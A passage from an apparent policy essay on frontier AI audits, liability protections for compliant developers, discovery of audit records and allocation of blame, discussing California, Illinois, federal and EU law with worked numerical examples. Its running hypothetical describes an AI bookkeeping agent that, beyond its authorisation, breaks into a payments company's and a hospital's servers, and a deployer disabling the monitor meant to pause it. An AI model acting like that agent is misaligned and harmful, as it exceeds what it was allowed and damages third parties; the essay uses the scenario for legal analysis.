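These recommendations have no legal force unless the legislature acts. Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing frontier AI, wanted Newsom to call a special session or use his existing powers.

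### Objections to mandatory audits

Industry groups argue that a state cannot require audits when hardly anyone is qualified to perform them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes a letter in which the California Chamber of Commerce and other associations call the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent" and complain that auditors lack common procedures, rules of professional conduct and sufficient resources. Strict conflict-of-interest rules could worsen the shortage, since many people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them.

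The committee concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of a system for deciding who may audit and by what standards. If the committee is right, the letter is a good argument for a register, although its signatories were opposing the bill that created one. Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, replied that a new market would draw people into the work, but a voluntary scheme may not create much of a market. The shortage also matters less for frontier developers than for the thousands of businesses that use AI. To use invented numbers again, if five developers each needed a team of 15, the state would have to find only 75 people.

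Technology associations raised a second objection, that AB 1405's protections for auditors' employees who report wrongdoing duplicated similar ones in federal and state law. The Chamber of Commerce doubted that the seven-member commission then proposed in SB 813 could master standards for every industry that uses AI. The legislature dropped the commission and told the agency to consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies.

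SB 813 also requires the agency to accept earlier audits that meet its requirements, as far as practicable, which should save developers from paying twice for the same work. But the agency will have to check who chose the earlier auditor, because a developer could otherwise use this rule to submit a lenient report.

The most serious objection is that auditors depend on the firms they audit for access and computing. METR's inquiry, for example, relied on computing credits from OpenAI. By contrast, Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* describes a state centre at Binghamton University where more than 80 scientists will test models on publicly supported computers. Developers can't replace these scientists or withhold their computing, but the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly, so it could not have examined the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging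 Face attack.

An auditor therefore needs a legal right to see the developer's models and records, and funding that doesn't come from the developer. Anthropic has proposed a similar arrangement. Evaluators would see an unredacted risk report and the company's most capable models, and could publish their disagreements with the company as long as they protected confidential information. The government could fund the evaluators directly or arrange a common pool of funding. Anthropic would itself face these evaluations, so its support is some evidence that developers could accept them.

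California's panel suggests a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors, but the money would go to CalCompute, a planned public computing service. Auditors might benefit if the service gave them computing time. While audits are voluntary, though, a surcharge gives developers another reason not to buy one. A charge on every large developer, whether or not it commissioned an audit, would avoid this.

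### Five questions to ask about an audit regime

| Question | Strong answer | California's laws now | November 2026 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the auditor? | The state, by lot among qualified auditors | The developer | The state would consider assigning auditors |
| Who pays? | A pool that all large developers pay into | The developer | The developer, with a surcharge for public computing |
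| Who rechecks the work? | A second team, on a random sample | Nobody routinely, but the agency can investigate complaints | The state would receive unredacted findings |
| Who can dismiss the auditor? | Only the state, for reasons set out in law | The developer, and the state for misconduct | The state could also revoke a licence |
| Is the auditor liable for a careless report? | Yes, up to an amount it can pay or insure | Uncertain for outsiders | No reported change |

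The last question is difficult because the client is best placed to sue a careless auditor, and a developer is unlikely to complain that its auditor was too lenient. Outsiders have much weaker rights. In Bily v. Arthur Young (1992), the California Supreme Court held that financial auditors generally owe a duty of care only to the client, so investors who relied on a careless audit usually could not sue for negligence. A court might be more sympathetic to the payments company, whose servers were damaged, but nobody has yet brought such a case against an AI auditor.

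Even if victims could sue, an auditor is far more likely than a developer to be unable to pay the damages. Suppose an auditor with $5 million in assets could save $300,000 by skipping part of its work, with a 2% chance that this would lead to a judgment that wipes out those assets. Its expected loss is $100,000, so liability alone doesn't deter it. If the state rechecked one report in ten, always caught the omission in the reports it rechecked, and then withdrew a licence worth $10 million, the expected loss would be $1 million. Unlimited liability could also drive away the few qualified auditors, who might face claims many times larger than their fees. A legislature would probably do better to cap auditors' liability for carelessness, require insurance up to the cap, and leave liability unlimited for reports the auditor knew were false.

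## Deciding what compliance is worth in court

A developer can follow every rule, pass its audit and still release a model that hurts someone. If the victim sues, the court has to decide how much compliance should count in the developer's favor. A legislature can leave this to judges or settle it in the statute. Developers have less reason to join a voluntary scheme if compliance helps them too little in court, but if it helps too much, they lose their incentive to take precautions that an auditor can't see.

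### Six possible effects

| Effect of compliance | What it means for a victim who sues for negligence |
|---|---|
| None | The court ignores compliance when it decides whether the developer took reasonable care |
| Evidence | The court may weigh compliance together with everything else |
| Rebuttable presumption | The court must conclude that the developer took reasonable care unless the victim disproves it |
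| Affirmative defence | The developer wins if it proves that it met the stated conditions, even if it was careless in other ways |
| Protection unless reckless | The victim must show that the developer knew of a serious risk and ignored it |
| Full immunity | The victim loses whatever the developer did |

The table runs from weakest to strongest, but the labels are only a rough guide. A victim who sues for negligence already has to prove carelessness, so a presumption that disappears once the victim offers some evidence of carelessness hardly changes the case. A presumption that only unusually strong proof can overcome is worth much more. An affirmative defence can come close to full immunity if its conditions are easy to meet.

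### The ordinary American rule

Unless a legislature chooses otherwise, breaking a safety statute can establish negligence, but complying with one is only evidence of reasonable care. Compliance isn't conclusive because a safety statute usually sets a minimum for ordinary conditions. A driver doing 55 in thick fog may be negligent even if the speed limit is 60. Courts take a similar view of industry custom. In The T.J. Hooper (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for cargo lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although most owners did not supply them.

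The rule suits SB 53 well. A developer writes its own framework, so keeping its promises is weak evidence of care if it promised little. A developer may also have run every test it promised but ignored an engineer who warned that the results looked wrong.

The same rule can discourage developers from joining a voluntary scheme. A developer that joins gives future claimants a new standard to accuse it of breaking, and gets only some evidence that helps its defence in return.

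### How SB 813 lost its protection

California's SB 813, which created the voluntary tier of independent verification organizations, offered developers much more legal protection in an earlier version. On 26 March 2025, its author replaced the bill's unrelated original text with a plan for private bodies, designated by the Attorney General, to certify AI models and applications. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a model's certification at the time of an injury would have been an affirmative defence to any claim for personal injury or property damage, except one for intentional misconduct.

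The committee's analysis called this "near total immunity", which covered deployers and users as well as developers. In one of the analysis's examples, a company buys a certified self-driving system, notices serious safety problems, and deploys the cars anyway. If a car kills a pedestrian, the family can't recover damages from the company or the developer. The analysis added that deployers would have a reason not to examine a certified product, because a company that doesn't know about a danger cannot have caused the harm intentionally.

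At a hearing on 29 April, the bill's author agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken due care. Deployers lost their protection. A claimant could overcome the presumption with any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. Since the claimant would have needed such evidence anyway, the new version probably gave developers little protection.

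The committee approved the amended bill unanimously, but another committee kept it from advancing in May, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). The bill returned in January 2026 as a plan for a state commission, apparently without the presumption, and the Senate passed it 31 to 7.

Under the final law (text in GovBuddy), the fact that an audit has been performed to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. Courts would have done much the same without this clause. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who opposed the 2025 version, had argued that judges could already consider whether a company met a meaningful standard. The clause mainly makes it harder for a claimant to keep the audit out of the case. Because it refers only to whether the audit took place, a developer could mention an audit that it failed, although the claimant would then presumably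 introduce the findings.

Under a second clause, failing to meet one of the scheme's standards does not by itself make a company liable, which reduces the risk of joining. A claimant can probably still offer the failure as evidence of carelessness, but it carries less legal weight than breaking a safety statute.

### Illinois's SB 3444

An Illinois bill would have protected developers only from the largest claims. Under SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a developer that met certain conditions would not have been liable for "critical harms". These meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage, that a frontier model caused or materially enabled. The harm also had to come about in one of two ways:

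- someone created or used a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- the model acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a crime if a person did it

To qualify, the developer had to publish a safety and security protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a report on its risk assessments at release. The developer lost the protection if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

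The protocol needed only a high-level summary of seven subjects, including testing, danger thresholds and cybersecurity. One was "whether and how" the developer would use outside assessors, so a developer could comply by saying it would use none. The bill did not require an audit. Developers could also redact both documents to protect trade secrets or security.

The duty to follow the protocol applied only before release. The protocol had to describe how the developer would monitor a deployed model, but the protection apparently did not depend on whether the developer carried out that monitoring. A developer could skip both documents for a new model if it did not reasonably foresee any material difference from one it had already evaluated in a similar way.

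A developer with a similar protocol had two alternative routes. It could agree to be bound by safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, or it could sign an agreement giving a federal agency access to its models for research and evaluation, whatever the results. Either route would have deemed the developer compliant with the whole subsection that contained the recklessness limit, so its lawyers might have argued that the limit no longer applied. The Illinois act would also have deemed a developer compliant if it complied with another state's substantially similar framework, which might have let Californian developers qualify through SB 53.

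The $1 billion threshold would also have discouraged some precautions. If victims had an even chance of winning an ordinary claim, a developer would expect to pay $450 million for an accident that did $900 million of property damage, but almost nothing for one that did $1 billion. A precaution that reduced the damage from $1 billion to $900 million would therefore have increased the developer's expected bill by about $450 million. The protection would have weakened liability most for harms just above $1 billion, which a developer with $30 billion could easily pay for. It would have made less difference to a $300 billion catastrophe, because the same developer could pay only a tenth of the damages anyway.

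The bill seems to have died in committee. The last action listed in the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026) extended a committee deadline to 24 April, and experts told Fortune (2026) that month that the bill was unlikely to pass. Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which requires yearly audits. The X Radio reported that, under an amendment, SB 315 gives private citizens no new right to sue. The ordinary rule therefore still determines the effect of compliance, although a defence lawyer might argue that the amendment also stops victims from using a breach of SB 315 to establish negligence.

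### What the laboratories asked for

OpenAI testified in support of SB 3444, and many people criticised it for doing so. In May 2026, according to *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026), the company told the Illinois Senate that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". It said it had backed the bill for other reasons, including consistency with emerging national standards, and had not commented on the protection from lawsuits. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed SB 315.

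The dispute resumed on September 15, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that the government should not give AI laboratories a liability exemption, "which is what they are asking for". FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* reports that he also warned against giving them a "blank check on liability". He argued that the best safeguard was to hold them responsible for what they build.

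Three days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay calling for leading developers to slow down together. He wanted the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". *Don’t Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers* (Wright, 2026) quotes him as wanting it "for antitrust reasons". Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, so a waiver might let two developers agree to test their models for longer without anyone suing them over the agreement. The payments company could still sue either of them for its $4 million.

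OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for weeks and did not think it needed even Amodei's narrow antitrust waiver. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* also cites antitrust experts who thought existing law already allowed companies to coordinate against catastrophic risks. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, objected that companies seeking both new regulations and an antitrust exemption might be trying to keep out competitors. In October, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a "broad exemption from antitrust liability" to pursue a coordinated slowdown. That goes further than Amodei's waiver, but it still concerns competition law.

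The public requests of that autumn do not support Bessent's claim. The closest thing to a request for immunity was OpenAI's support for SB 3444, but OpenAI had disowned the immunity part of the bill four months earlier.

Bessent repeated the charge on CNBC on 21 September. In *If AI is going to destroy humanity*, Pringle (2026) quotes him imagining laboratories that warned of a 10% chance of an "extinction-level event" and asked the government to remove their liability. Refusing immunity makes sense for harms a developer could pay for, but liability helps least with extinction because nobody would be left to sue.

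Antitrust law can still affect how careful developers are. In the earlier race example, fear of losing sales to a rival doubled the cost of investigating odd results. If rivals agreed to delay together, they could remove that added cost, but they might also use their meetings to restrict competition in other ways.

### Narrower kinds of protection

Other proposals limit protection to particular claims. Dean Ball's opt-in certification plan resembles the March 2025 version of SB 813, but it covers only harm from customers' misuse of a model, and a developer would lose the protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. If a criminal used a certified model to write malware, the victim could not recover damages from a developer that had only been careless. Victims can seldom trace such malware to a model, so this would weaken liability less than it seems.

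The federal RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would protect a developer from claims over its product's errors when a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the product to serve a client. To qualify, the developer must publish a model card, which describes the product, and a model specification, and keep both up to date, according to the bill's text, published by the U.S. Congress. Particle's *Lummis Introduces RISE Act to Shield AI Developers From Lawsuits* reports that the immunity would not cover recklessness, wilful misconduct or fraud, and that professionals would remain legally responsible for their decisions. A doctor can check an AI system's advice before acting on it, so the bill leaves liability with someone able to prevent some of the harm. But the doctor cannot retrain the model, and the developer would get immunity for describing the product, whether or not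 it was safe. The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025*.

Ohio has had a comparable law for data security since 2018. A business that suffers a data breach has an affirmative defence to tort claims that it failed to take reasonable security measures. To use this defence, it must prove that it had a written security programme, followed it, and reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as the ISO 27000 standards. When the framework changes, the business has a year to conform to the new version. Compliance is voluntary, and the law does not set a minimum standard for businesses that stay out.

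Ohio's defence and the one in the first AI version of SB 813 are both affirmative defences, but Ohio's is much narrower. It covers one kind of failure, and established standards already describe how to prevent it. A similar defence might work for model-weight security, which outsiders can inspect fairly well. It would suit capability tests much less, because experts do not agree on what makes a test adequate.

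The FRONTIER Act would give auditors far more protection than any of these laws gives developers. Its July text (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) makes a licensed verification organization immune from claims over a catastrophic risk that it assessed. The only exception is for deaths and serious physical injuries caused by the auditor's wilful misconduct, which victims must prove by clear and convincing evidence. A business that lost only property could not sue the auditor, even if the auditor had lied. This protection might attract auditors to a field that has few, but it leaves the government almost solely responsible for keeping them honest.

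### One $400 million claim

Suppose the bookkeeping agent breaks into a hospital group's servers instead of the payments company's. It shuts down equipment, 120 patients suffer serious injuries, and their claims come to $400 million. The developer had followed every rule and could afford to pay. Whether a protection would have stopped the patients' claims against the developer depends on its scope:

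| Protection | Payments company's $4 million claim | Patients' $400 million claim |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813, March 2025 | Blocked if the model was certified | Blocked if the model was certified |
| SB 813, as enacted | Goes ahead, with any audit as evidence | Goes ahead, with any audit as evidence |
| SB 3444 | Goes ahead, because the harm is too small | Blocked unless the developer was reckless or acted intentionally |
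| Ball's proposal | Probably goes ahead, because the customer did not misuse the model | Probably goes ahead, for the same reason |
| RISE Act | Goes ahead, because no learned professional used the agent | Goes ahead, for the same reason |
| Ohio's law | Goes ahead, because it is not about stolen personal data | Goes ahead, for the same reason |

To compare the six legal effects, we can multiply all the costs and harms in the first two-precaution example by four. An accident then does $400 million of harm. The required hacking tests cost $12 million a year, and the investigations that no outsider can see cost $4 million. The investigations reduce the yearly chance of an accident by three percentage points, which prevents $12 million of expected harm a year. They therefore save the developer money only if it is liable for more than one third of the harm.

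The chances of success below are invented, for a case in which every victim sues and the court cannot tell whether the developer carried out the investigations.

| Effect of compliance | Patients' chance of winning | Expected damages after an accident | What the investigations save the developer each year | Does it pay for them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | $240m | $7.2m | Yes |
| Evidence | 50% | $200m | $6.0m | Yes |
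| Rebuttable presumption | 35% | $140m | $4.2m | Yes, just |
| Affirmative defence | 20% | $80m | $2.4m | No |
| Protection unless reckless | 10% | $40m | $1.2m | No |
| Full immunity | 0% | $0 | $0 | No |

As compliance is given more weight in court, the developer stops investigating at some point between the presumption and the affirmative defence. Society then loses $8 million a year, which is the harm the investigations would have prevented minus their cost.

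The safe range is smaller when some victims never sue. If only 70% of accidents led to a claim, the liable share would be 35% with compliance as evidence and 24.5% with the presumption. The developer would then stop investigating even under the presumption. A lawmaker should therefore be most reluctant to grant protection where victims have trouble tracing the harm.

### Paying developers to join

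The calculation so far assumes that the law requires the hacking tests. If they are part of a voluntary scheme, the protection also has to be strong enough that the developer chooses to join.

A developer that stays out of the scheme faces a 60% chance of losing a claim. Its cheapest choice is to skip the tests and pay for the investigations, which leaves a 7% yearly chance of an accident. This costs it $4 million plus $16.8 million in expected damages, or $20.8 million in all. Joining makes sense only if it costs less:

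| Reward for joining | Developer's cheapest cost if it joins | Does it join? | Precautions it takes | Society's yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $23.2m | No | Investigations only | $32m |
| Evidence | $22.0m | No | Investigations only | $32m |
| Rebuttable presumption | $20.2m | Yes | Both | $28m |
| Affirmative defence | $16.8m | Yes | Tests only | $36m |
| Protection unless reckless | $14.4m | Yes | Tests only | $36m |
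| Full immunity | $12.0m | Yes | Tests only | $36m |

The presumption gives the best result here, but only within a narrow range, because the developer joins and keeps investigating only if a victim's chance of winning against a certified developer is between one third and 40%. A legislature could not draft a presumption precisely enough to keep the chance in that range, since the presumption's effect would depend on judges and juries. With a stronger reward for joining, every developer might join and society would still be worse off than with no scheme.

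Making the tests compulsory avoids the problem. The developer then takes both precautions even if compliance counts only as evidence, and society's cost is $28 million. So a legislature that can require a practice has little reason to offer protection from lawsuits in return for it. California's SB 813 makes the scheme voluntary and counts compliance only as evidence, so it gives developers little legal reason to join, although customers or insurers might still demand audits.

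### Arguments for protection

Developers can reasonably complain that they cannot tell in advance what ordinary negligence law requires of them. In the hospital example, a developer that has met every published standard still has an even chance of losing $400 million. The requirements may also differ across fifty states. Kolstad and colleagues showed that this kind of uncertainty can lead firms to take too much care as well as too little, and too much care could mean withholding a useful model. A clear defence would also help insurers set premiums. The case for such a defence is strongest for a deployer that a single judgment could bankrupt.

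Experts may also be better than juries at setting standards. A jury considers one accident after it has happened, which can make the danger look more obvious than it was. A standing body of specialists can compare many models and revise its standards. A group of academics and civil society experts supported SB 813 in 2025 partly because independent experts could adapt faster than government agencies. But this justifies deference only if the standards are demanding and independent of the developers.

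The third argument is that protection persuades developers to join a voluntary scheme. This argument matters most where a legislature lacks the votes to make audits compulsory. But the reaction to SB 813 suggests that protection may not be enough. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology trade association, opposed the 2025 version even though it offered AI companies near-total immunity. They objected that terms such as "heightened care" were vague and that the industry was excluded from the certifying bodies.

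### Arguments against protection

If meeting the minimum ends a developer's liability, the developer has no legal reason to do more. The Judiciary Committee warned of a "check-the-box" approach, in which certified developers would have little economic reason to keep looking for new dangers. The best evidence for this concern is Rogers's finding that injuries fell after some medical device makers lost their protection from lawsuits.

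An affirmative defence would also reduce the patients' expected compensation from $200 million to $80 million. The patients, their families and their health insurers would bear the other $120 million, although they had no part in choosing the standard. A legislature could create a compensation fund, as Congress did for vaccine injuries, but SB 813 did not include one.

Standards can also become obsolete before anyone replaces them. A coalition of consumer and technology groups pointed out that, under the March 2025 version of SB 813, a certificate could have protected a developer even while the Attorney General was removing the body that issued it. Ohio's one-year period for catching up may be reasonable for office computers, but several new frontier models can appear in a year. If compliance is treated as evidence, a court can consider that the standard was out of date, which it may be unable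 to do if compliance is a fixed defence.

The arguments against protecting compliant developers from liability are stronger when the rules are compulsory, because a legislature does not need to reward developers for doing what the law already requires. A voluntary scheme may need to offer some reward, and careful design of the protection can limit the harm it does.

### Limiting a protection

A legislature could limit the protection to the practice that the auditor checked. If the auditor confirmed only that the hacking tests took place, the developer could use the certificate against a claim that it failed to run them, but not against a claim that its engineers ignored the results. The certificate could also lapse when the developer changes the model, or when the state removes the auditor that issued it.

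Instead of making claims harder to win, the legislature could limit how much a certified developer pays. Suppose a certified developer had to pay the first $150 million of harm from any accident, even if no one proved it negligent, and was protected from the rest. It would then be liable for 37.5% of the harm from the hospital accident. It would join the scheme because its total yearly cost would be $20.5 million instead of $20.8 million, and it would keep investigating because the investigations would save it $4.5 million. The patients would receive $150 million without having to prove negligence, though that is less than the $240 million they could expect on average from an uncertified developer.

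A legislature can set a sum of money more precisely than it can set a chance of winning. But the right sum depends on costs that only the developer knows, and no single figure suits every accident. With liability capped at $150 million, the developer would pay in full for an accident like the one at the payments company, but for only 15% of the harm from a $1 billion accident. Cutting the yearly chance of that larger accident by three percentage points would be worth $30 million a year to society, but the developer would spend no more than $4.5 million a year on it.

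## Using audit records in lawsuits and dividing blame between developer and deployer

An audit can help a careful developer defend itself or help a victim prove that a careless developer ignored a warning. A claimant suing for negligence has to show what the developer knew and did, and the developer holds most of that evidence. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Ryan Calo predicts that courts will not impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if the courts see AI as socially useful. Claimants would then have to prove carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards.

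American courts let each side demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. It usually starts only after the claimant has set out facts that make the claim plausible, so the payments company would need some evidence before it could demand the developer's logs. A published audit could supply that evidence. The logs might then show that the developer skipped a test, or ran it and saw the agent break into a server.

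A developer may try to keep an internal report out of court by arguing that its lawyers commissioned it for the lawsuit. This argument is weaker if the law requires the report. After a 2019 data breach at the bank Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over an outside firm's report on the breach, because the bank would probably have wanted a similar report even without a lawsuit.

### The reason to write less down

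Better records raise the liable share, but a firm that controls its own records can respond by creating fewer of them. In the two-precaution model, notes from investigating odd results raised the share from 50% to 70%, and the firm preferred not to investigate. A legislature could keep those findings out of court, or it could require enough records that a firm gains little by not looking:

| Treatment of records | Firm's cost without investigations | Firm's cost with them | Does it investigate? | Liable share that results |
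|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm decides what to write, and claimants can use all of it | $6.0m | $6.1m | No | 50% |
| Courts cannot use the findings of investigations | $6.0m | $5.5m | Yes | 50% |
| Required logs raise the share to 70% whether or not the firm investigates | $7.2m | $6.1m | Yes | 70% |

Both changes reduce society's cost from $9 million to $7 million, but victims recover more under the required logs. The logs don't need to reveal as much as the investigators' notes for the firm to investigate. With these numbers, it would do so if the logs alone raised its liable share to 52%, even if its notes then raised the share to 70%.

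The law also has to stop firms from deleting the logs. In the United States, a company's general duty to preserve evidence starts when it should expect a lawsuit. Before then it can usually delete files under its ordinary policy. SB 53 requires a developer to keep for five years whatever it redacts from its published documents, but has no similar rule for complete test logs.

### Four rules on who can use a report

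| Rule | What a victim can do with the report | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | Read it, trace the harm and use it in court | Developers write less, and attackers learn about security gaps |
| Disclosure through a judge | Use the parts the judge releases, often under an order not to share them | The victim must already know enough to sue |
| Confidential report to a regulator | Nothing, unless a court orders the developer to produce its own copy | Victims may never learn what harmed them |
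| Public report barred from court | Learn what happened, but prove it with other evidence | The other evidence may not exist |

Developers may not report incidents even when their reports would be confidential. In May 2026, an attack involving hundreds of packages hit RubyGems, a public software registry. According to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), independent researchers later linked the attack to OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI said it was investigating. The EU's AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents to a regulator, but the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says OpenAI did not report this one. The institute suggests that uncertainty about what the duty covers may partly explain why.

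Aviation uses the fourth rule. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates American air accidents and publishes its conclusions, but a federal statute bars the use of the Board's accident reports in suits for damages. The Board's regulations still let the parties use its investigators' factual reports. A victim's family can therefore cite the maintenance history investigators collected, but not the Board's opinion on the probable cause.

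Cockpit voice recordings have their own rule, which keeps them secret unless a judge allows disclosure. The judge examines the recording in private and lets the family have parts of it only if the material already public is not enough for a fair trial. The judge then limits who may hear those parts.

These protections make it easier for witnesses to speak frankly, but they depend on an independent investigator with legal power to collect the facts. METR had no such power at OpenAI. If a legislature barred a developer's own incident reports from court without giving victims another source of facts, it would protect the developer more than the investigation. A better rule would protect an independent investigator's conclusions while leaving the underlying logs available to both sides.

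### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union relies on court-ordered disclosure, with a penalty for refusing. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Like the 1985 law it replaces, it makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even without proof of carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires.

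The Directive expressly treats software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's computer or the maker's servers. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. A frontier developer that sells access to its model would therefore count as a manufacturer, and so would the bookkeeping company, because it built an agent with the model as a component.

Suppose the hospital patients from the earlier example live in the EU. They have to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link, but the Directive helps them in several ways:

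1. If they present enough facts to make their claim plausible, such as server logs pointing to the agent, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. It must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets.
2. If the developer fails to disclose that evidence, the court presumes that the model was defective.
3. The court presumes the same if the patients show that the model broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of injury, or that it obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use.
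4. Once the patients have established a defect, the court presumes that it caused their injuries if such defects typically cause injuries of that kind.
5. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes the defect, the causal link or both, provided the patients show that what they cannot fully prove is likely.

The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

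The penalty for refusal applies only to evidence the developer has. A developer that never recorded its test results has nothing to withhold, so the Directive works best alongside a rule that makes developers keep records. The EU's AI Act requires most makers of general-purpose models to document their training and testing, and victims can use the Directive to obtain those records. If a developer breaks a safety rule, a court may also presume that its product was defective, although courts will have to decide which of the AI Act's duties count as product safety requirements.

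Compliance does not give the developer immunity, because a model can meet every requirement and still be less safe than the public is entitled to expect. The developer has a defence if the law required the defective feature, but this will seldom be true of a frontier model. A more useful defence applies if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Developers will probably use this defence often, since so much about their models is poorly understood. It would fail if outside researchers had already published the defect.

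Only individuals can claim compensation under the Directive. It covers death, injury, and damage to property or data, but not damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes. The patients could therefore sue under it, but the payments company would have to rely on each country's ordinary liability law.

### Changing a product after its sale

A company becomes a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into use. The EU's product safety rules define substantial modification for some products. For others, a change is substantial if the original risk assessment did not foresee it and it creates a new hazard or raises the risk.

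The bookkeeping company would probably have made such a change if it retrained the model on hacking manuals, but not if it only taught the model its invoice format. A developer therefore has reason to state in its risk assessment which kinds of fine-tuning it expects, although a broad description leaves it responsible for more of what customers do.

Someone who modifies a model can avoid liability if the defect is in a part the change did not affect. The original developer also remains liable for defects present when it released the model, and for updates under its control.

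### National laws and the abandoned directive

The Directive takes effect through national law, which each member state had until 9 December 2026 to pass. If a country is late, a victim there generally cannot rely on the Directive against a private company. Courts must interpret existing national law in line with the Directive as far as they can, but this may not allow them to apply a presumption that national law lacks. Models on the market before the deadline stay under the old rules, which did not mention software.

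Countries can make the rules stricter or weaker only where the Directive allows it. A lawyer should therefore check three things in each country: whether its new law is in force, whether it has limited the defence for undiscoverable defects, and how its courts order companies to disclose evidence. Disclosure may vary most in practice, because many European courts have much less experience ordering it than American courts do.

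The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault. AI Standard of Care, a website about AI liability, lists the directive's main provisions as court-ordered disclosure and a presumption of causation when a company's breach of the rules had led to harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", and confirmed the withdrawal that October. Henna Virkkunen, an Executive Vice-President of the Commission, argued that the proposal would have produced different rules in different countries.

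The withdrawal matters most to victims whom the Product Liability Directive doesn't cover. The withdrawn proposal would have covered businesses as well as individuals, so it could have helped the payments company obtain the developer's test logs. Whether the company can get such help now depends on the country where it sues.

### Who controls each practice

A court with audit records still has to decide whether the developer, the deployer or both were at fault. Liability should fall mostly on whoever had control over the failure, because it can encourage a precaution only if it falls on someone able to take it.

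| Practice | Who usually controls it | What can change this |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer | A deployer controls any training it adds |
| Testing | The developer for general abilities, the deployer for its own use | A deployer may lack the access to test for deeper faults |
| Fine-tuning | Whoever does it | The developer may restrict what customers can train |
| Tool access | The deployer | The developer may supply the tools or set the defaults |
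| Monitoring | Both, since each sees different activity | A deployer running published weights on its own computers monitors alone |

The communication scholar Martin Hilbert divides responsibility in a similar way. The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI* describes his five layers of choices: the system's objective, its training, its deployment, the user's instructions, and care after release. He argues that a developer remains responsible for known kinds of failure even if it could not predict the particular output.

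Blame is harder to divide after several companies have changed a model. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, thinks a developer has a stronger case that harm was unforeseeable if somebody else retrained the model and its behaviour changed substantially. He is much less persuaded by the argument that the model itself broke the chain of causation. A developer that releases a volatile system without proper controls probably remains responsible, provided the general kind of harm was foreseeable. A new California law, AB 316, settles part of this question. Under the law, companies that develop or use an AI system cannot escape liability by blaming the technology, according to Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026).

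*Acting with AI* (2026) proposes using the log of exchanges between user and system as the main evidence, so that a court can find where the agent departed from what the user authorised. For the invoice agent, the log would show that the builder asked only for $20,000 and that the agent chose the break-in. A court would also need the developer's test records to judge whether the developer could have trained the agent to behave better, since the log would not show this.

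### A $50 million loss

Suppose the invoice agent does $50 million of damage to the payments company's servers. The developer had supplied a monitor that pauses the agent whenever it tries to enter an outside system, but the bookkeeping company switched it off because it slowed down debt collection. Outside researchers had already shown that the model sometimes breaks into servers, but the developer's tests missed the fault. The audit records prove both failures. The court assigns 60% of the blame to the developer and 40% to the bookkeeping company. These numbers are invented.

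Under several liability, each company owes only its own share of the damages. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full amount from either company, which can then ask the other to contribute. A contract might also include an indemnity, which would require the bookkeeping company to reimburse the developer for everything the developer has to pay.

| Rule | Deployer's assets | Victim receives | Developer bears | Deployer bears |
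|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several | $5m | $35m | $30m | $5m |
| Several, with indemnity | $5m | $32m | $27m | $5m |
| Joint and several, with or without indemnity | $5m | $50m | $45m | $5m |
| Either rule, no indemnity | $100m | $50m | $30m | $20m |
| Either rule, with indemnity | $100m | $50m | $0 | $50m |

The victim did not sign the contract, so the indemnity cannot reduce what either company owes the victim. But under several liability, the indemnity can still cost the victim money. The bookkeeping company owes $20 million to the victim and $30 million to the developer, and has only $5 million. If the two creditors divide the $5 million in proportion to their claims, the victim gets $2 million instead of the full $5 million it would get without the indemnity.

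American states differ on which rule applies. In California, defendants who share fault are generally jointly liable for a victim's economic losses, such as repairs, but only severally liable for losses such as pain and suffering. Under California's rule, the payments company could therefore collect its whole repair bill from the developer.

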